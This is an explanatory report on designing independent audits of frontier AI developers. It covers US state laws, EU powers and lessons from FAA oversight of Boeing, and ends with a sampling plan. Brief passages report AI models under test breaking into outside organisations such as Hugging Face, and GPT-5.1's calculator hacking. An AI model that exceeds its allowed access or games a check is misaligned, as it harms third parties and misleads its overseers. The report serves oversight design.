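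Illinois is the only US state that requires independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first meet both conditions, whichever is later. Developers that train such models but have less revenue must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, but they do not need an audit, regardless of how dangerous their models are.

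A developer above the revenue threshold must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The Act defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must cover ten subjects, including tests for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its models. The state therefore sets the subjects of the audit, but the developer writes most of the rules that the auditor will check, and vague rules are easier to comply with than precise ones.

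The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, though the developer may require that they be read on its premises or forbid copying. The Act does not specify who decides what is reasonably necessary if the two disagree.

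The Act's audit provisions contain no sampling rule. They require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which could bring in the sampling methods of financial auditing, but frontier AI has no accepted equivalent yet. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", and the sample size she needs depends on how she interprets that phrase. If she takes it to mean that fewer than 5 percent of cases break the rules, she needs a random sample of about 59 cases from a long list, with no violations, to conclude this with 95 percent confidence. A threshold of 1 percent raises the sample to about 299.

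The report must also describe the audit's methodology, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain any material deviation from the requirements. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. The Act does not explicitly require auditors to state the size of each population, how they drew the sample, or what they left out. If they include these details in the methodology section, readers can work out how much the audit establishes.

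The Act limits the audit to Section 10, which covers the framework and related disclosures. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describe the audit more broadly, as a check of compliance with the Act. Section 15 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An auditor can examine incident handling indirectly, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents, but she is not required to compare the developer's incident log with its reports to the state.

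California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The bill creates a framework for independent assessments of AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Ramos's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Newsom signed a second bill the same day. Despite the word "requiring" in that headline, McNerney's office had described SB 813 as a voluntary framework in which a state agency would oversee independent verification organisations. A developer can therefore decide whether to be assessed under SB 813.

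The 2025 version of the other California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register where AI auditors would enrol and people could report misconduct by them. Such rules can keep incompetent auditors out, but they do not determine how many of a developer's records an auditor examines or who selects those records.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks but does not require an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. This means no outsider is required to draw a sample. Brundage and colleagues found that neither the RAISE Act nor California's earlier frontier AI law, SB 53, covers harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly covers them.

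In the EU, the regulator can choose what to examine. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 and 92, it can demand documents, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer cannot exclude a model by declining to take part, and it risks a fine if it refuses access. But the Commission may evaluate a model only if the documents are insufficient to assess compliance or if it is investigating systemic risks, so evaluations will probably follow warning signs rather than a regular schedule. Article 92 sets no sample size. It also focuses on models, and Davis and colleagues cite criticism that the AI Act focuses too little on the systems built around them.

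Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. That appears to leave each company and its auditor to decide what to examine and how to sample it. A company that agreed on a narrow scope would face no legal penalty.

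Earlier that month, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a developer can hear about projects that aren't on any list prepared for visitors. Whether they improve coverage will depend on the terms. If the company assigns their projects, it still chooses the sample. If they can search its records and draw cases without asking permission, they could achieve more than the Illinois audit, and could start before the first of those audits in 2028.

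### Test environments that reached outside organisations

A fault in a test environment can harm outsiders before the developer has released anything. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. In the same month, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AISI's runs differed in that AISI had deliberately left internet access on.

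No US state required an independent audit of these environments at the time. The developers may still have checked them or hired someone to do so. The breach doesn't show whether they did, because it could have happened if no auditor had examined the environment, if an audit had missed the fault, or if someone had changed the settings after a correct audit.

The first explanation seems the most likely for outside audits, but this is an inference from Brundage and colleagues' finding that assessors at the end of 2025 concentrated on models and seldom examined the controls around them. That finding does not cover the developers' internal checks. If those checks existed, the April date suggests that they either did not reach the faulty evaluations or did not detect the fault for some time.

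An annual audit would be a weak defence against misconfigured environments. If an environment is misconfigured for three months and the auditor examines it on one random day in the year, there is a 25 percent chance that the fault is present that day. She would do better to test whether the company checks its own environments before every run. In a design test, she would ask who must confirm that an environment is isolated, and whether a run can start without that confirmation. In an operation test, she would randomly sample past runs from the computing records and compare their actual settings with the approved ones. The sampled population should include runs in contractors' environments, since mistakes can arise where one company's system connects to another's.

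Auditors may not learn of such faults under the Illinois law. None of its ten subjects for the framework mentions test environments, though the one on internal use might cover them. Its definition of a critical safety incident requires death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. On a plain reading, a model under test could break into another company's computers without meeting any of these conditions, and the developer would not have to report it to the state. An auditor could then find substantial compliance without checking the settings of any test environment, unless the developer had promised in its framework to control those settings.

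## What carries over from airline surveillance to AI audits

An AI regulator could copy the way the FAA oversees airlines. It would divide each developer's work into standard areas, set an interval for inspecting each area, and send extra inspectors where risk scores are highest. The FAA itself has had trouble keeping to such a system. Even a regulator with enough inspectors would need to know whether AI meets the conditions the system depends on.

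### The comparison with aviation

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) draws lessons for AI audits from three industries, including aviation. It cites a rate of about one commercial airline accident per two million flights and borrows three tools from aerospace engineers. Checklists prompt designers to think about known failures. Traceability links each part of a design to the requirement it serves. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways a design could fail and try to prevent each one.

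Raji and colleagues warn that people can tick boxes without thinking, so a checklist should ask them to describe what they did. They also caution that traceability is difficult for a learned system because it is hard to say what a model's weights mean, let alone which requirement they serve. Finally, they warn that small risks add up. At one accident per two million flights, the chance of at least one accident is 63 percent over two million flights and 95 percent over six million.

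The method is designed for a company's own employees to use, partly because outsiders can often see only a model's outputs. But employees have to be free to report bad news, and some employees at Boeing were not.

Mökander warns that an analogy can carry unchecked assumptions from one field into another. He is writing about financial audits, but the warning applies equally to aviation. He also notes that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mishandling rather than broken components, so a safety auditor has to examine the organisation as well as its product.

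Brundage and colleagues draw lessons from aviation but do not treat it as a gold standard. They attribute its safety record partly to a commercial incentive, since few people would fly if flying were dangerous. That incentive is weaker for an AI developer when the harm falls on people other than its customers, as it did when agents under test broke into Hugging Face.

### Six assumptions behind airline surveillance

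None of these authors proposes copying the FAA's inspection schedule. The table shows how well the assumptions behind it hold in each field.

| Assumption | Airlines | Learned systems | Developers' processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a stable list of things to inspect | Mostly, with gaps among contractors | No | Partly, if auditors also use computing records |
| Items of one kind resemble each other | Mostly | Copies of a version do; answers to similar requests may not | Automated controls do; human decisions vary |
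| Past findings predict future ones | Partly | Weakly after a new version | Plausible, with little evidence so far |
| Operators report their own errors | Often, in return for leniency | No; people must report for them | Sometimes |
| Inspectors have legal access | Yes | To public versions, rarely to weights or user logs | Usually only if the developer agrees |
| Accidents are numerous enough to check the sampling | No, but incidents may be | For common faults, using private logs | No |

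An airline's maintenance programmes and aircraft are easy to list, and most will still be there next year. Lists are least reliable where other companies do the work. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) reports that FAA inspectors did not know all of Boeing's suppliers. One inspector had compiled a spreadsheet of more than 700 direct suppliers, but it left out the suppliers' own suppliers. Nobody can list every input to a learned system, but a developer's procedures are more like an airline's, because an auditor can compare the developer's register of models with its computing records.

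When items resemble each other, a fault in one is a reason to check the rest. Manufacturers rely on this resemblance in a first article inspection. They measure a part from the first production run against the design requirements, and repeat the inspection if the design, equipment or factory changes. Boeing's 787 has seven fuselage sections, and one supplier did its first such inspection on the 534th section it made. Only one of the seven sections had a complete first article inspection, and it was also the only one without reported manufacturing errors. Chance alone would produce that match one time in seven, so it is weak evidence that the inspections prevent errors.

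Two copies of a model with the same weights and settings have the same tendencies, which makes them even more alike than aircraft parts. AI developers could therefore adopt the rule of inspecting again after every change. But a small change in wording can change the result, so one request does not represent others like it, and auditors still need a random sample of requests.

Past findings are a better guide to future audits if inspectors also record where they found nothing. The FAA's database of manufacturer audits does not list the processes that passed. More than 45 percent of the findings at Boeing concerned 2 of the 15 elements of its quality system, but without a record of what inspectors examined, the FAA cannot tell whether these elements were the worst or just the most inspected. A new version of an AI model can make old findings about it obsolete. Developers' procedures probably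 change more slowly than their models, so past findings about procedures may be a better guide, but auditors will need several years of results to confirm this.

Boeing itself disclosed about 63 percent of its nearly 1,100 cases of noncompliance in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. The FAA waives penalties for the company, as it does for airlines, if it promptly discloses a violation and fixes the cause. A model can't be relied on to report its own errors, as GPT-5.1's calculator hacking showed, but its developer can report them. Brundage and colleagues describe an incentive like the FAA's, with reduced penalties for companies that find a violation through an audit, disclose it and correct it. Such an incentive works only if violations carry penalties. Under the Illinois law, a break-in by a model under test may not even be reportable.

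FAA inspectors have legal access to hangars and factories, but at Boeing they seldom made unscheduled audits or worked outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, so they missed tasks done on other shifts, such as pressurising aircraft. AI auditors usually need the developer's consent, except where laws such as those in the EU and Illinois give them access. They could leave similar gaps if they examined only the public product in its normal settings.

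Even in the airline industry, accidents are too rare to show whether inspections work, so regulators use incidents instead. A large AI developer can measure common faults in its conversation logs, but a catastrophic failure may never have appeared there. There are too few known failures of developers' procedures, such as the misconfigured test environments of 2026, to compare developers' failure rates.

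The FAA's system of inspection areas and intervals suits developers' procedures better than model behaviour. Random selection and a record of every inspection rely on the fewest assumptions, so AI auditors should adopt both.

### Delegated certification

The closest parallel to an AI audit is the FAA's oversight of aircraft manufacturers. The FAA has too few staff to approve every design and part, so US law allows it to delegate some of this work. In 2005 the FAA created a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, under which a company selects and manages employees who approve designs or inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The FAA then checks a sample of their work. By 2015 about 80 organisations had this authority, and one manufacturer approved about 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

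Like aircraft manufacturers, AI developers test their own products, and outside auditors check some of their tests. But the FAA delegates authority to the manufacturers' employees, sets the standards they apply, and can take that authority back. AI developers began testing their models without a regulator asking them to, so in most places there is no delegated authority to withdraw.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) presents Boeing as a warning for AI regulation. It quotes a finding that in fiscal year 2014 the FAA oversaw "only 4 percent of personnel conducting certification work on FAA's behalf". The original sentence, in the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), continues with "at suppliers". The figure therefore covers only employees stationed at the outside firms that make components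 for six companies, not all delegated staff. The FAA reviewed 16 of these 411 employees.

The FAA reviewed 16 of the 411 employees, or 4 percent, and all 16 worked for one company, which employed 257 of the 411. It reviewed none of the 154 who worked for the other companies, and none of the 101 who were based abroad. The sample's size would not be alarming in itself. If the FAA had drawn the 16 at random from the 411 and found no problems, it could have ruled out a prevalence above about 17 percent.

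The same audit describes an inspector who was responsible for nearly 400 delegated employees but reviewed the work of only nine, partly because of limited resources and travel. The auditors' statistician recommended reviewing almost 60, enough to estimate a percentage to within 10 points with 90 percent confidence. For a large group, the required sample is 1.645² × 0.25 / 0.1², or 68, and correcting for a group of 400 reduces it to 58. Even if the inspector had chosen the nine at random and found no problems, up to 28 percent of the employees could have been doing faulty work.

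The FAA had given its staff no guidance on how to draw a sample. In the six oversight teams the auditors reviewed, 70 of 159 members did not complete the minimum number of inspections. Some teams thought one inspection per technical specialty was enough, but the FAA required one per person. Roughly half of the 123 findings from team audits at five companies were minor, such as using a company's marketing name instead of its official one.

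The auditors recommended guidance on sampling the employees. The FAA wanted the guidance to address the "level of review" of certification functions instead. The FAA's wording has some merit, because one faulty procedure can affect every employee's work. But inspectors would still need a sampling rule to choose which work to review.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and later reforms

Flight control software called MCAS contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concludes that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An auditor who checked only for compliance with that process might have found nothing wrong.

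Reviewing more employees at suppliers might not have helped either, because the FAA's gap in understanding was about the software's design. The 4 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about the cause of the crashes, but it supports Clark and Hadfield's broader argument that the FAA knew too little about the work it had delegated.

FAA guidance was also weak on new technology in an existing aircraft model. Developers create a similar problem when they give an existing AI model new tools. An auditor should ask whether such a change triggers a new risk assessment.

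Some Boeing employees found it hard to act on the FAA's behalf. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39 percent of Boeing's authorised representatives perceived undue pressure from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. After the crashes, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections. An expert panel required by the Act made 53 recommendations, and the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) accepts them all.

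The FAA also took over issuing airworthiness certificates, the last approval before delivery, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. It scheduled these inspections in advance, so Boeing could no longer submit an aircraft without notice and leave the inspector too little time. The FAA was slower to resolve allegations of undue pressure. Of 34 that Boeing reported, it had closed 14 by the time of the DOT Office of Inspector General's 2024 audit, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days.

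In August 2023, FAA officials asked to give Boeing back the authority to issue certificates. One of them had seen a steady improvement in quality, but his own data showed that the average number of problems per 737 inspection had risen by about 0.09 a month since December 2020, or nearly three per aircraft in total. Inspectors may have become better at finding problems, but the data did not show that quality had improved. The FAA could not produce any written criteria for returning the authority. In January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight.

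The FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, compared with the 54 required. Inspectors chose what to audit based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. More audits chosen this way can leave the same gaps. The FAA accepted all 16 of the auditors' recommendations but was still testing a draft of its revised rules for auditing manufacturers, according to its *2026 AVS Workforce Plan*.

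Clark and Hadfield propose an alternative to delegation in which governments would license independent private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from them. A company's managers could not give these regulators orders as they can employees, but the company would still be a customer, and the pollution auditors in Gujarat reported false readings for the plants that paid them. An AI regulator that relies on developers' own tests should also do what the FAA did not do for Boeing and decide in advance which results would lead it to check more of the tests or take over the testing.

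### A plan for 120 auditor-days

Suppose an AI regulator oversees four developers and divides each one's safety process into nine areas. These might be the eight areas from risk assessments to staff reports, plus contractors' work, which the FAA's experience with suppliers suggests adding. Counting each area at each developer as one cell gives 36 cells for the year. The regulator has 120 auditor-days, and an auditor can examine five randomly drawn cases from a cell's records in one day.

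In this invented example, the regulator rates six cells as high-risk, and 10 percent of their cases are faulty. In 29 other cells, 2 percent of cases are faulty. The regulator rates the remaining cell as low-risk, but 20 percent of its cases are faulty. Auditors detect every fault in the cases they examine.

| Part of the plan | Days | Expected findings | What it can reveal | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
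| Minimum: one day in every cell | 36 | 6.9 | Missing records and widespread faults in any cell | A firm conclusion about any single cell |
| By risk: ten days in each of the six high-risk cells | 60 | 30 | How common faults are in those six cells | Any information about the other 30 |
| Random: one more day in each of 24 cells drawn by lot | 24 | 4.6 | Wrong risk ratings, and records tidied for scheduled visits | About seven findings that risk-based days would have produced |

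If the regulator spent all 120 days on the six high-risk cells, it would expect 60 findings instead of 41.5, but it would have no chance of discovering the misrated cell. The minimum alone gives a 67 percent chance of finding at least one fault there, and the random days raise this to 82 percent.

After the minimum of five cases, all clean, up to 45 percent of a cell's records could still be faulty. The minimum gives a tighter bound for all the cells together. If all 180 cases were clean, the average share of faulty cases, counting each cell equally, would be below 1.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. In a high-risk cell, 55 clean cases, including the minimum five, would lower that cell's upper bound to 5.3 percent.

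A single finding in a low-rated cell does not prove that its rating is wrong, because about three of the 29 ordinary cells will also produce one during the minimum audits. The regulator can hold back 12 of the 60 risk-based days until these results are in, then spend three days in each of four low-rated cells that had a finding. In 15 more cases per cell, the bad cell has an 83 percent chance of producing at least two further findings, compared with 4 percent for an ordinary cell. With this follow-up, the regulator misses about two findings in the high-risk cells.

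The random days should be unannounced and spread over the year, so that the regulator can compare their findings with those from scheduled visits to the same 24 cells. Only a large difference would be convincing. If auditors found 6 faulty cases in 120 on scheduled days and 12 in 120 on unannounced days, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18 percent of the time.

Software can run thousands of tests of model behaviour in a day, so auditors would spend most of their time choosing what to test and reading the results. For records that people must read, the plan is too small to find rare faults reliably. Even if all 600 cases came from one long list, they would have only a 45 percent chance of including a fault that affects 1 case in 1,000. If such a fault could be catastrophic, the regulator should use some of its risk-based days to examine the design of the control meant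 to prevent it.
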